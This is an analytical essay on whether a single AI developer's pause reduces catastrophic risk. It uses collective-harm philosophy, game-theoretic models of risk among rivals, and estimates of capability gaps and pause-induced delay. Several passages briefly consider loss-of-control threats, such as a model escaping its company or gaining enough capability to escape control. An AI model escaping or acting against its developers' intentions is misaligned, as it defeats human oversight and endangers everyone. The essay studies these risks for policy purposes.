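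Another philosopher, Garrett Cullity, appeals to fairness. If a group ought to prevent some harm, a member who leaves the work to everyone else treats them unfairly. Cullity accepts that fairness gives nobody a reason to go first, because a person who refuses to start isn't taking advantage of anyone. On this view, racing would be unfair for a developer whose rivals had paused, but not for one whose rivals were all racing.

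Nefsky objects to the appeal to fairness, arguing that a useless act cannot be anyone's fair share. She imagines a group pushing a car uphill. One member, Small, is an adult with the muscles of a two-year-old, so his pushing would neither move the car faster nor make the work easier for the others. It would be odd to tell Small that he owes the others a push. Nefsky calls this the superfluity problem, and she thinks it also undermines Parfit's principle and Kutz's account. Anyone who says that a person should take part must first show that taking part would do something.

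### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, tries to show this by separating helping from making a difference. People often give money or save energy because it "could help", and she thinks this is a good reason even when no single contribution changes the result. Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, states her conditions. An act that could be part of what causes an outcome could help to bring it about if, when the person acts:

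- the outcome may come about;
- the outcome may fail to come about;
- it may fail at least partly because too few people act in this way.

In Drops of Water, the suffering may continue because too few people give their pints, so each person has a reason to give one. Nefsky contrasts this with a driver who has paid for parking until six o'clock, when it becomes free, but adds another coin anyway. The police see the extra time on the meter and leave the car alone, so the coin is part of the reason the driver gets no ticket. The coin still does not help, because the driver was never at risk of a ticket for paying too little.

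Fanciullo objects with a case called One Mechanism. You have a pint of water, and instead of other donors there is a machine that will release either 9,999 pints into the cart or none. If it releases them, your pint adds a drop that nobody will notice, and if it doesn't, your pint relieves nobody. All three conditions hold, yet pouring in your pint seems pointless either way.

Nefsky could answer that the third condition concerns a lack of acts, and machines don't act. Fanciullo then replaces the single machine with 9,999 machines, each as likely to release a pint as one of the original donors. On that answer, you have a reason to add your pint if the others are people but not if they are machines, even though your water would do the same thing in both cases. In a last variation, everyone else on Earth will die unless enough water reaches the cart, and the answer still implies that you have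 no reason to add yours.

Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024) raise a more general objection to Nefsky's account in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*. People with limited time have to choose between good causes, so a theory should explain how strong each reason is. Nye and colleagues argue that, other things being equal, the strength of a reason to contribute is proportional to the contribution's expected benefits. This explains why helping to organise a union is usually a better use of an afternoon than arguing with strangers on social media. They think Nefsky's account cannot explain such comparisons unless it measures how much an act helps by its chance of making a difference.

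Nye and colleagues illustrate the problem of superfluous contributions with a case from Nefsky. Three people find two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 each and gives no change. One has a $5 bill, another a $10 bill and the third only a quarter. The two bills together buy three bars, with or without the quarter. Putting in the quarter would be a generous gesture, but its owner has at most a weak reason to do so. Nye and colleagues conclude that a reason to make a gesture that helps nobody, if it exists at all, is much weaker than a reason to do something that could benefit someone. They allow that fairness, virtue or helping may be part of why people should contribute, as long as these reasons also grow stronger or weaker with the expected benefits.

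In *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, Gunnemyr (2021) argues that people sometimes have a reason to act even when their act would not change the outcome. They have a reason to do what makes a good outcome more secure, meaning closer to happening within the range of relevant possibilities. Suppose a lawn dies if more than 100 people a day walk across it, and 150 do. If one of them walks around it, the lawn still dies, but saving it now requires only 49 others to do the same, instead of 50. This fits the common feeling that it is better not to add to the damage. Gunnemyr applies the same account to pre-emption and overdetermination.

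Much depends on which possibilities are relevant. If the other 149 people are certain to keep walking, it is hard to see what good lowering the number from 50 to 49 does. The demand for proportion is also a problem here. Unless the reason weakens as the chance of saving the lawn falls, someone might spend effort on a doomed lawn that could have saved another one.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

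Replaceability raises a separate problem, because an act that someone else would otherwise do may still have a large effect. In *Against Utilitarianism*, Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons. George is in poor health, has small children and has few chances of other work. If he refuses a job in weapons research, it will go to a chemist who has no scruples and would probably pursue the research with more zeal. A utilitarian would tell George to accept, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly.

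George might hope that nobody else will take the job. Venkatesh suggests that this possibility and the possibility of a more dangerous replacement might cancel out. Let p be the probability that the job stays empty, and suppose that a replacement would do r times as much harm as George. Refusing lowers the expected harm only if

(1 − p) × r < 1.

If the job has a 10 percent chance of staying empty, a replacement who does about 11 percent more harm than George would cancel the benefit of refusing. If the chance is 50 percent, the replacement would have to do twice as much harm as George.

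Williams doubts that George should take the job, whatever this calculation shows. He thinks each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do, and that utilitarians cannot make sense of this idea or of the integrity that goes with it. In his other example, a captain is about to shoot twenty captives but will let nineteen go if Jim, a foreign visitor, shoots one. Williams objects to utilitarians treating the answer as obvious, though he doesn't insist that Jim should refuse.

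Glover sides with the utilitarians about what matters, but he does not accept the excuse at face value. If it worked in general, it would cover a hired killer or the overseer of a gas chamber, since somebody can always be found for such jobs. He argues that people who use it usually count only the work itself and forget the other effects of taking it on:

- A scientist who refuses can look for more useful research, which the person who takes the weapons job might never have done.
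- Refusing on principle can make weapons research less respectable among colleagues. If the scientist accepts, the disappointed applicants will do nothing of the kind.
- Someone who has refused can campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite.
- A scientist who takes the job in order to do it slowly must keep up a deception for years, which may damage their honesty and self-respect.

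Small effects can also reinforce themselves, in what Glover calls spirals. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls, which leads more people to sell. Similarly, one refusal might make the next easier.

Williams doubts that George's refusal would influence others, since George is not a public figure and the other chemists have probably already made up their minds. Glover admits that an obscure scientist with a large family to support might have no good reason to refuse, but points out that it could matter a great deal if someone like Bertrand Russell refused. A leading AI developer is much more like Russell than George. Rivals, governments and its own staff watch what it does, so it cannot assume that its choice will influence nobody.

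Glover objects to avoiding these calculations by asking "what if everyone did that?" He argues that an accurate description of the act has to include that someone else would otherwise do it. If every scientist took a weapons job only when another would certainly take it instead, the result would be no worse than if only one did. Leaving out other people's behaviour can be dangerous. A country in a nuclear stand-off might disarm alone because the world would be better if every country disarmed, and then be destroyed. A developer that asks only what would happen if every developer paused could make a similar mistake.

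Glover also considers a principle he takes from the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that lies may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Glover's main objection is that others may suffer so that one person can avoid taking part in wrongdoing. If Jim refuses to shoot, nineteen people die who could have lived. Glover thinks the principle attracts us partly because we admire people who live by it, but a person can have an admirable character and still make the wrong choice. This objection is strong when refusing makes the outcome worse, but much weaker when the outcome would be the same either way, because refusing then leaves no one else worse off.

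### When rivals would replace all the work

Suppose a developer knows that its rivals will do everything it declines to do, just as soon and just as dangerously, and that its decision will influence nobody. Its restraint then cannot lower the probability of catastrophe, so by premise 7 of the inefficacy argument, the prospect of catastrophe gives it no reason to hold back. The accounts above differ on whether this conclusion follows.

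| Account | Does the developer have a reason to hold back? |
|---|---|
| Expected consequences (Kagan, Nye and colleagues) | Not from the catastrophe, since the expected difference is zero |
| Parfit's group principle | Yes, if its work belongs to the set of acts that together cause the catastrophe |
| Complicity (Kutz) | Only if it shares a project with the others, which competitors normally do not |
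| Helping (Nefsky, as Fanciullo describes her view) | No, because the rivals' decisions have already settled the outcome |
| Security (Gunnemyr) | Yes, if the rivals' stopping still counts as a relevant possibility |
| Side effects (Glover) | Not from the weapons-like work itself, though freed staff and money could do some good elsewhere |
| Integrity (Williams) | Yes, since it is responsible for what it does itself, though other reasons may outweigh this one |

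Attributing integrity to a company is awkward. Williams was writing about a person's deepest commitments, so his argument applies more naturally to the founders and researchers who must decide whether to do the work.

Chappell defends the utilitarian answer in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020). On this view, if everyone else is determined to cause a harm and certain to succeed, joining in breaks no sensible rule, and the fault lies with the others. Chappell sees a problem only when people who all follow the same moral theory together cause a harm that matters under that theory. A careful lab surrounded by reckless ones can use this defence. It is much weaker if every lab would rather stop and keeps going only because it expects the others to continue, since then there are no reckless labs to blame.

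In practice a developer cannot be certain that its rivals will continue. This uncertainty matters more for a developer than for someone with a pint of water, because in One Mechanism the pint makes no noticeable difference whether or not the machine releases the rest. A developer's restraint may make no difference if even one rival continues, but if they all stop, it determines whether anyone builds the system. Suppose there are three rivals, each with an independent 1 in 10 chance of stopping. The chance that all three stop is 1 in 1,000. Even on the expected-consequences view, the developer then has a reason to hold back, unless doing so would make things worse when at least one rival continues.

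A reason to hold back can be outweighed by other reasons. On Gunnemyr's account, for example, a developer could have some reason to stop but a stronger reason to continue because of the good it could do by staying. A duty to hold back whatever the consequences would require something like an absolute ban on building dangerous systems. Glover distrusts such bans because there is no clear way to decide which acts to ban, and a long list of bans may leave a person with no permissible option when two of them conflict.

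A developer with no reason to stop alone may still have a strong reason to try to change the situation that makes stopping useless. Venkatesh compares replaceable acts with the clothing industry, where a manufacturer that treats its workers better may lose orders to a harsher competitor. He suggests that such cases may need a political and collective solution. For AI developers, that would mean supporting a limit on the speed of development that binds all of them at once. A developer can do this whether or not it pauses, though rivals and governments may find its support more convincing if it has already given something up.

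## How do the risks from several developers combine?

Most of the philosophers' examples involve thousands or millions of people who know little about one another, whereas frontier AI has a handful of large developers who watch and react to one another.

Each developer has a stronger reason to hold back when there are few developers. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) draws on the economist Thomas Schelling to explain why restraint often fails in large groups. When an actor keeps the whole gain from a harmful act but bears only a share of the harm, its share shrinks as the group grows. Extinction is worse for the actor than this suggests, because dying is no less harmful to it when others die too. As Polborn (2025) puts it in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, "dead is dead". A large actor may also gain enough from safety to provide it alone. *Examining AI Safety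 as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) suggests that powerful states could do this, but warns that states acting separately might also provoke one another to race.

A developer can see roughly how far behind its rivals are today, but it can't see who will lead next year. Dasdan cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose reasoning model in early 2025 suggested that capabilities can spread quickly and that a lead may not last.

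Rivals' reactions could increase or cancel the effect of a pause. But even if rivals carried on as before, the effect would depend on how the developers' separate risks combine.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

A public good benefits everyone, including people who did nothing to provide it. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes three ways individual contributions can combine. The amount of the good provided may depend on the sum of all contributions, the smallest contribution (the weakest link) or the largest (the best shot). Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates these with a city's defences. If the wall's strength depends on the builders' total work, every builder's effort counts. If attackers can climb over the lowest stretch, only the laziest builder's section counts. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, one good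 builder can protect the city.

Hirshleifer shows that people neglect a public good less under the weakest-link rule than when contributions add up, because nobody else can make up for their neglect. He also shows that they neglect it more under the best-shot rule, because everyone can hope that somebody else will do the work. Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed this pattern in experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*.

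Safety from AI could depend on developers' contributions in three ways. It depends on their sum if danger grows with everyone's activity, on the weakest link if the most reckless developer can cause a catastrophe alone, and on the best shot if one developer can discover and publish a safety method that protects everyone. These rules leave out chance and timing. A dangerous developer may avoid catastrophe by luck, and the developer that finishes first may matter more than either the safest or the most reckless.

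### Independent risks

Suppose that three developers each have probability p of causing a catastrophe, and that one developer's success or failure has no bearing on the others'. The world escapes only if all three avoid disaster, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)³. If one developer withdraws and nobody replaces its work, the probability is 1 − (1 − p)². The withdrawal therefore lowers the risk by

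[1 − (1 − p)³] − [1 − (1 − p)²] = p(1 − p)².

This is the chance that the developer would have caused a catastrophe and that neither of the others would have.

| Risk from each developer | Total with three | Total with two | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.1% | 19.0% | 8.1 points |
| 50% | 87.5% | 75.0% | 12.5 points |
| 90% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 0.9 points |

One developer's withdrawal reduces the risk most when each developer's risk is moderate. The reduction peaks at about 14.8 percentage points, when each developer has a one in three chance of causing a catastrophe. At very high levels of risk, the reduction almost vanishes because of overdetermination, meaning that several causes are each enough to produce the outcome. If the two remaining developers are each 90 percent likely to cause a catastrophe, one is very likely whether or not the third withdraws.

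Each further withdrawal would reduce the risk by more than the one before. If three developers each have an independent 90 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the first to withdraw lowers the total risk by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 9 and the third by 90. If each has a 10 percent chance, the reductions are 8.1, 9 and 10 points. The more dangerous the developers are, the more the value of one withdrawal depends on whether others follow.

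Independent cumulative hazards (H) add up, so removing one of three equal developers always cuts the total by a third. If each developer has a 90 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, H falls from 6.9 to 4.6, but both values are so high that catastrophe remains almost certain.

Developers' failures are probably not independent, however, because developers use similar methods. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven alignment techniques and tentatively conclude that many of them would fail under the same conditions. They give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion times if the failures were independent, but 10 percent of the time if the failures always coincided.

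Shared failures lower the combined risk from several developers if each developer's own risk stays the same, because one developer is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose three developers use a training method that has a 20 percent chance of containing a hidden flaw. If it does, each has a separate 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and otherwise none does. Each developer's overall risk is 10 percent, and the total for all three is 17.5 percent. If their risks were independent, the total would be 27.1 percent. One withdrawal lowers the total by 2.5 points when the flaw is shared and by 8.1 points when the risks are independent. If all three were certain to succeed or fail together, one withdrawal would change nothing.

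### First to arrive

Perhaps only the first powerful system matters, because whoever builds it can stop or overtake everyone else. Polborn describes a model of this kind by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which the first team to succeed ends the race and only that team's safety counts. The probability of catastrophe is then

q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + q₃r₃,

where q is each developer's chance of arriving first and r is the chance that its system would cause a catastrophe if it did. If all three developers have a risk of 10 percent, the total is also 10 percent, and it stays there if one withdraws. If their risks differ, a withdrawal shifts the total towards the risk of whoever takes the developer's place, so the total rises if a safer developer leaves the race.

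The withdrawal may also change when the first system arrives. Suppose each developer has the same constant chance of succeeding in any month, and the first of the three succeeds after 12 months on average. If one withdraws, the average wait rises to 18 months. The extra six months help only if somebody uses them to make the first system safer.

The number of rivals may also affect how safely each one works. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the industry's resources, they spend a larger share of them on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a certain number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects achieving AGI to do more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in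 the race, so it might as well try to win (quoted in UChicago Harris, 2026).

This way of combining the risks depends on a large and lasting lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough. A very advanced system might let its owner dominate rivals who are many steps behind, but not rivals who are one step behind and could catch up by stealing the model. But they accept that a developer could pull far ahead if each system made the next one much easier to build. RAND, a research organisation, has proposed a framework for judging when economic feedback turns a temporary lead into a lasting one.

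### The most reckless developer decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers groups in which any one member can take a step that affects everyone. Even if all the members want what is best for everyone, some will overestimate the benefits, and the most optimistic member decides for the rest. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, but it took only one, a grazier named Thomas Austin who thought that a few could do little harm.

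If N actors each have an independent probability p of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If five actors each have a 20 percent chance of taking a dangerous step, the chance that at least one does is 67 percent. If one actor drops out, it falls to 59 percent. The formula is the same as for independent risks, but p is now an actor's chance of taking a dangerous step rather than its chance of causing a catastrophe.

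The average can hide large differences between actors. Suppose one of the five has a 60 percent chance of going ahead and the others have 10 percent each, so the average is still 20 percent. The chance that at least one goes ahead is then 74 percent. It falls by 3 points if a cautious actor drops out, but by 39 points if the reckless one does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome of AI development in this way.

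Bostrom and colleagues propose that actors in this position become less willing to act alone. Each can ask how much to trust its own optimism if everyone else with the same choice has decided against acting. In one of their examples, a lone actor should go ahead whenever its estimate of the benefit is above zero, but if there are four actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero.

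A reply on an internet forum, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Acting alone has sometimes turned out well. The arithmetic shows only that a harmful step becomes more likely as more actors can take it, not that a given step is harmful.

The reverse problem arises when one actor can block something good. Bostrom and colleagues mention treaties that every signatory must ratify. Similarly, if a common rule took effect only once every developer agreed, the most reluctant one could block it.

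The unilateralist's curse arises from honest mistakes, but Polborn finds that competition can produce a similar result among developers who understand the danger. In his model, each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but a catastrophe occurs if the least restricted version passes an unknown danger level. A developer that is more careful than its most reckless rival reduces its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions too. All developers are equally reckless in equilibrium, where none gains by changing course alone. How reckless they can be depends only on the preferences of the developer that most wants to win.

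In Polborn's example, the benefit of winning is a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe. The table gives the probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium, calculated from his formula.

| Number of developers | Being stronger helps moderately | Being stronger is nearly decisive |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |

In Polborn's model, two rivals are the worst case. With more rivals, a slightly stronger system is less likely to beat them all, so each developer has less to gain from taking risks. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, including Polborn, reach the opposite conclusion about adding rivals. In their model developers race to be first, whereas in Polborn's every developer has a product to compete with. If one of three developers left, the other two would become somewhat more cautious in the race to be first, but slightly more reckless in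 Polborn's model.

With weakest-link dangers, the value of one developer's restraint depends on how careful the others are. A reckless developer can remove most of the danger by holding back if every other developer is careful, but in Polborn's model its restraint achieves nothing if another is just as reckless. Hirshleifer's hopeful result may not carry over to AI, because his contributors have no reason to want to be the weakest link, whereas a developer gains an advantage from being less careful than its rivals.

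### Harm that accumulates

Danger may also build up across developers. As their systems become more capable and more widely used, their combined contribution may pass a threshold that nobody can locate in advance. This is Kagan's threshold case with a few large customers instead of many small ones. Each developer is much more likely than a single shopper to push the total past the threshold, because its contribution covers more of the range where the threshold might lie.

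Suppose the danger level is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 units of AI use, and total use is heading for 60. The probability of passing the danger level is then 60 percent. If a developer responsible for 15 units withdraws and nobody replaces it, the probability falls to 45 percent. If rivals replace 10 of the 15 units, it falls to 55 percent. These reductions last only if total use stops growing.

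The danger also grows the longer a model is in use, because each month gives it another chance to act against its developer's intentions. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) calls the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world "state hazard." In an illustrative scenario in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three labs share a hazard that carries a 75 percent risk over 18 months.

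How much one developer adds to the combined risk depends on what determines that risk. If it depends only on the most capable model in use, a developer in third place adds nothing while it stays there. If it depends on how many copies of models are running, every developer adds something.

### Which structure fits which danger?

Loss of control probably combines independent risks with the weakest link. A model that escapes from one company can endanger everyone, however careful the others are. If companies are about equally careful, p(1 − p)² is a reasonable first estimate of how much one withdrawal reduces the risk, but it is too high to the extent that the companies share blind spots. Researchers could give several companies' models the same safety tests and check whether they fail the same ones. If one company's models failed far more often than the rest, its restraint would matter most.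 The "first to arrive" case becomes more plausible if the leader starts to widen its lead, and less plausible if several companies stay within a few months of one another.

Misuse fits the weakest link more closely, because attackers need only one suitable model and can choose whichever combines useful abilities with poor safeguards. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a contest between attackers and defenders, using estimates from a panel of language models. When both sides get each new model, attacks become more frequent as models improve, rising from 0.27 to 0.34 on the paper's scale, while defenders are only slightly better off. The outcome depends most on how far the defenders' model is ahead of the attackers'. A developer can therefore reduce misuse by giving a new model only to defenders, but the benefit shrinks once attackers can get an equally good one elsewhere. Records of which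 models attackers use, and how quickly they switch when they lose access to one, would show how much a single company's decision matters.

Some misuse also adds up across developers, because more people have the means to attack when more systems are widely available. If attacks fell after one popular model became unavailable and stayed lower, that would be evidence that each developer adds to the danger.

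Racing pressure is more a cause of other dangers than a separate catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that countries may find it harder to adopt safety measures that slow development if they think other countries are not doing the same. This pressure can raise every developer's p at once and speed up the gradual handover of power to AI systems. The pressure adds up if each new competitor makes the others hurry, but in Polborn's model the developer that most wants to win sets the pace for all of them. Researchers could investigate which happens by checking whether companies test their models for less time after a competitor's launch than before it. If testing gets shorter whichever competitor launches, the pressure comes from all of them. If it gets shorter only after one company's launches, that company could relieve much of the pressure by slowing down.

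## How much time does one developer's pause buy?

Even if rivals carry on exactly as before, they need time to reach the point where a pausing developer stopped. Suppose the leading developer would finish a system with some dangerous ability in January, and its nearest rival would finish one in March. If the leader pauses for one month, such a system first exists in February. If it pauses for six months, such a system first exists in March, because the rival gets there first. A pause of D months by a developer with a lead of L months therefore delays the frontier by

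min(D, L),

the smaller of the two numbers. The lead is the time by which one developer is ahead of the next. A six-month pause with a two-month lead buys two months. The other four months buy no more time and leave the former leader four months behind its rival.

A trailing developer's pause causes no delay by itself, because the leader still finishes on the same date. But it can matter if another developer also pauses. Suppose the leader would finish in January, the second developer in March, and a third in August. A six-month pause by the leader alone delays the system by two months, and one by the second developer alone doesn't delay it. If both pause for six months, the system arrives in July, a delay of six months.

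### What rivals gain and lose

This accounting assumes that the pause doesn't change how fast rivals work. If it slows the nearest rival by s months, the delay becomes

min(D, L + s),

where s is negative if the rival speeds up. With a six-month pause and a two-month lead, slowing the rival by a month raises the delay from two months to three, and speeding it up by a month cuts the delay to one. A trailing developer affects the date only through s. If its pause helps the leader, the dangerous system arrives earlier.

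Several things could make s negative. Researchers may leave a pausing developer for one still training new models. Customers who want the newest model will buy it elsewhere, investors may follow them, and chip makers can sell rivals the chips the developer no longer orders. These transfers take time, so they probably matter more in a year-long pause than in a six-week one.

When a leader stops, its rivals also lose a source they learn from. Some use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The Decoder reports that Anthropic says Chinese labs keep up partly by using thousands of fake accounts to collect answers from American models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying so, but it also acts as if its research would help competitors. When the evaluation group METR studied how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence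 that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues on these grounds that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. The effect would be largest once a rival had caught up and had nothing left to copy. Suppose the rival in the example then advances at half the leader's old pace. It makes only two months' progress in the last four months of the pause, so the frontier ends up four months behind schedule instead of two. A rival that could only copy would get no further than the point where the leader paused, so the pause would delay the frontier by the full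 six months. This wouldn't apply to the big American labs, which do too much original research.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls America's lead "functionally illusory" if another country can distil its models or steal them. A developer that pauses would then have almost no time before the rival caught up, though the developer could use the pause to improve its security.

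A developer that finishes a system and withholds it delays public access, at most until someone else releases an equally good one. Withholding also stops rivals from distilling the system or using it as a research assistant. If the developer keeps the system secret, rivals may not learn that its abilities are possible. But customers may buy from those rivals instead, and withholding does not delay the creation of the most capable system in existence.

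### How far apart are the developers?

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The research group Epoch AI provides an independent check with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines models' results on many tests into one score.

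In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had tied for first place with 169 points. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166, the closest Google had come to the frontier since February. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in another issue that Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174.

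These points convert roughly into months. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models were four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones (which developers keep on their own servers). That suggests a rate of about two points a month, which would put Google six weeks behind in October and Anthropic's new model about two and a half months ahead of October's best. If progress has sped up since, the gaps in months are shorter. The gaps are also close to the margin of error in the scores. Epoch AI's estimate for an earlier model, GPT-5.2, is 152 points, with a range of 149 to 157.

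Amodei's claim about American companies therefore looks right, and a leading company can go from a tie to a clear lead in weeks. The figures for Chinese and open-weight models cover a wider range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists gaps on particular skills as well as an overall index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives separate measurements.

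| Comparison | Gap | Date of the evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, overall | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | 2023 to about the end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, overall | About 3 months | October 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, overall | 4 months | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months | July 2026 | AISI |
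| Open and closed models, reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | September 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, cyberattack skills | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 | Epoch AI |

The average gap of seven months for Chinese models fits Amodei's range, although the gap has been as short as four months and as long as fourteen. A more recent report, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), puts the possible gap at up to nine months.

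The gap in cyberattack skills between open and closed models may have shrunk and then grown again. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so its July result showed the gap narrowing. But AISI warned that open models might not match the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. In October the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, still scored slightly below both. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so the difference between their estimates isn't reliable evidence of a trend.

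These figures compare models that outsiders can use, so they understate the lead of a developer with a much stronger model in-house. Release dates also depend on business decisions, not only on ability. On the public evidence, a leading American developer that pauses alone directly delays the frontier by between zero and about three months.

### What a few weeks are worth

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude from METR's tests of public models that the abilities most useful for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Suppose, for illustration, that time horizons double every 3.6 months. A delay of t months then holds them back by a factor of

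2^(t/3.6).

The length of tasks the best models can manage grows by a factor of about 1.3 in six weeks, 1.6 in two and a half months, and 3.8 in seven months, which is the average Chinese gap. For example, if the best models could manage 27-hour tasks, models six weeks later could manage tasks of about 35 hours.

The length of the tasks a model can complete is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. Increasing that length by a factor of 1.3 might make no difference to whether the model could escape its developer's control, or it might be just enough to make escape possible. Whether people can use the time a pause buys to lower the risk is a separate question.

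### How much of a pause becomes delay?

A developer that announces a six-week pause may fall behind its own schedule by much less than six weeks. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, applied the group's AI Futures Model to Anthropic's plan to delay one pretraining run by six weeks while its other research continues. He estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that this postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial". Both could be right, since six weeks without a new product is a long time in a close race, even if the research hardly slows.

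A shorter wait can cause more delay if the developer repeats it. Lifland expects that if Anthropic waited its planned 14 days after each frontier model while AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. He stresses that these are medians with wide uncertainty. If only one developer waited, the size of its lead would still limit how much it delayed the frontier.

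Cutting research computing power also causes less delay than one might expect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models a lab that would take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. The lab normally spends half its computing power on making models more capable. If it spends a share x instead, the time T in months follows from

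2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

Cutting the share from 50 percent to 25 percent raises T from 18 months to 22.1 months. Cutting it to 5 percent raises T to about 33 months.

The delay is small for two reasons. Research speed depends on the square root of research computing power, so halving that power slows research by only 29 percent. The lab's total computing power also doubles every six months in this model, so a slower lab does more of its work later, when it has more chips. Under the same equations, a complete six-month halt at the start delays the end by only 2.4 months, because the lab resumes with twice as many chips. The same halt in the fifteenth month causes a delay of 5.2 months, because the lab has less work left in which to make up time.

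This assumes that a paused lab keeps getting new chips, although it might lose its income and investment. Computing power may also grow more slowly than the model assumes. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months. If the lab's computing power doubled at that rate and the full-speed period were still 18 months, halting for the first six months would set the lab back 3.2 months instead of 2.4.

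Other models make similar assumptions about computing power. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), the rate of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

In one formula, halving computing power while keeping labour the same leaves research at 73 percent of its original speed. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times as much computing power makes research about 1.9 times as fast, which implies that halving it would leave research at about 70 percent of its original speed. The two results are close, but the formulas rest more on judgement than on experiments in which a frontier lab cut its research budget.

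*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of time horizons. In that case, a developer whose computing power grew at half the usual rate for a year would end the year six months behind schedule. In two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the relationship between training computing power and time horizon was close to what the theory predicts. However, this test compared models of different sizes from the same family, so it doesn't show how a whole company's research would respond to slower growth in computing power.

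A pause may delay a developer even less if the developer would otherwise have had an accident. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back weeks to months. If more careful work avoids such setbacks, a slower developer may reach the same capability at about the same date. That would be good for the developer's business, but holding back would have gained little time.

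Much longer delays are possible when a rule binds everyone. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that from January 2027 companies use no more than 15 percent of their computing power to make AI more capable. They estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. If only the leading company obeyed the limit, and it had a two-month lead, the delay would be about two months, because its rivals would have caught up by then.

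### What happens to a lead when AI does the research?

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Estimates of the current pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and the estimate falls to 1.4 times if other labs' models are included. Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half, because a company with more productive researchers has good reason to give them more chips, and those chips speed up progress too.

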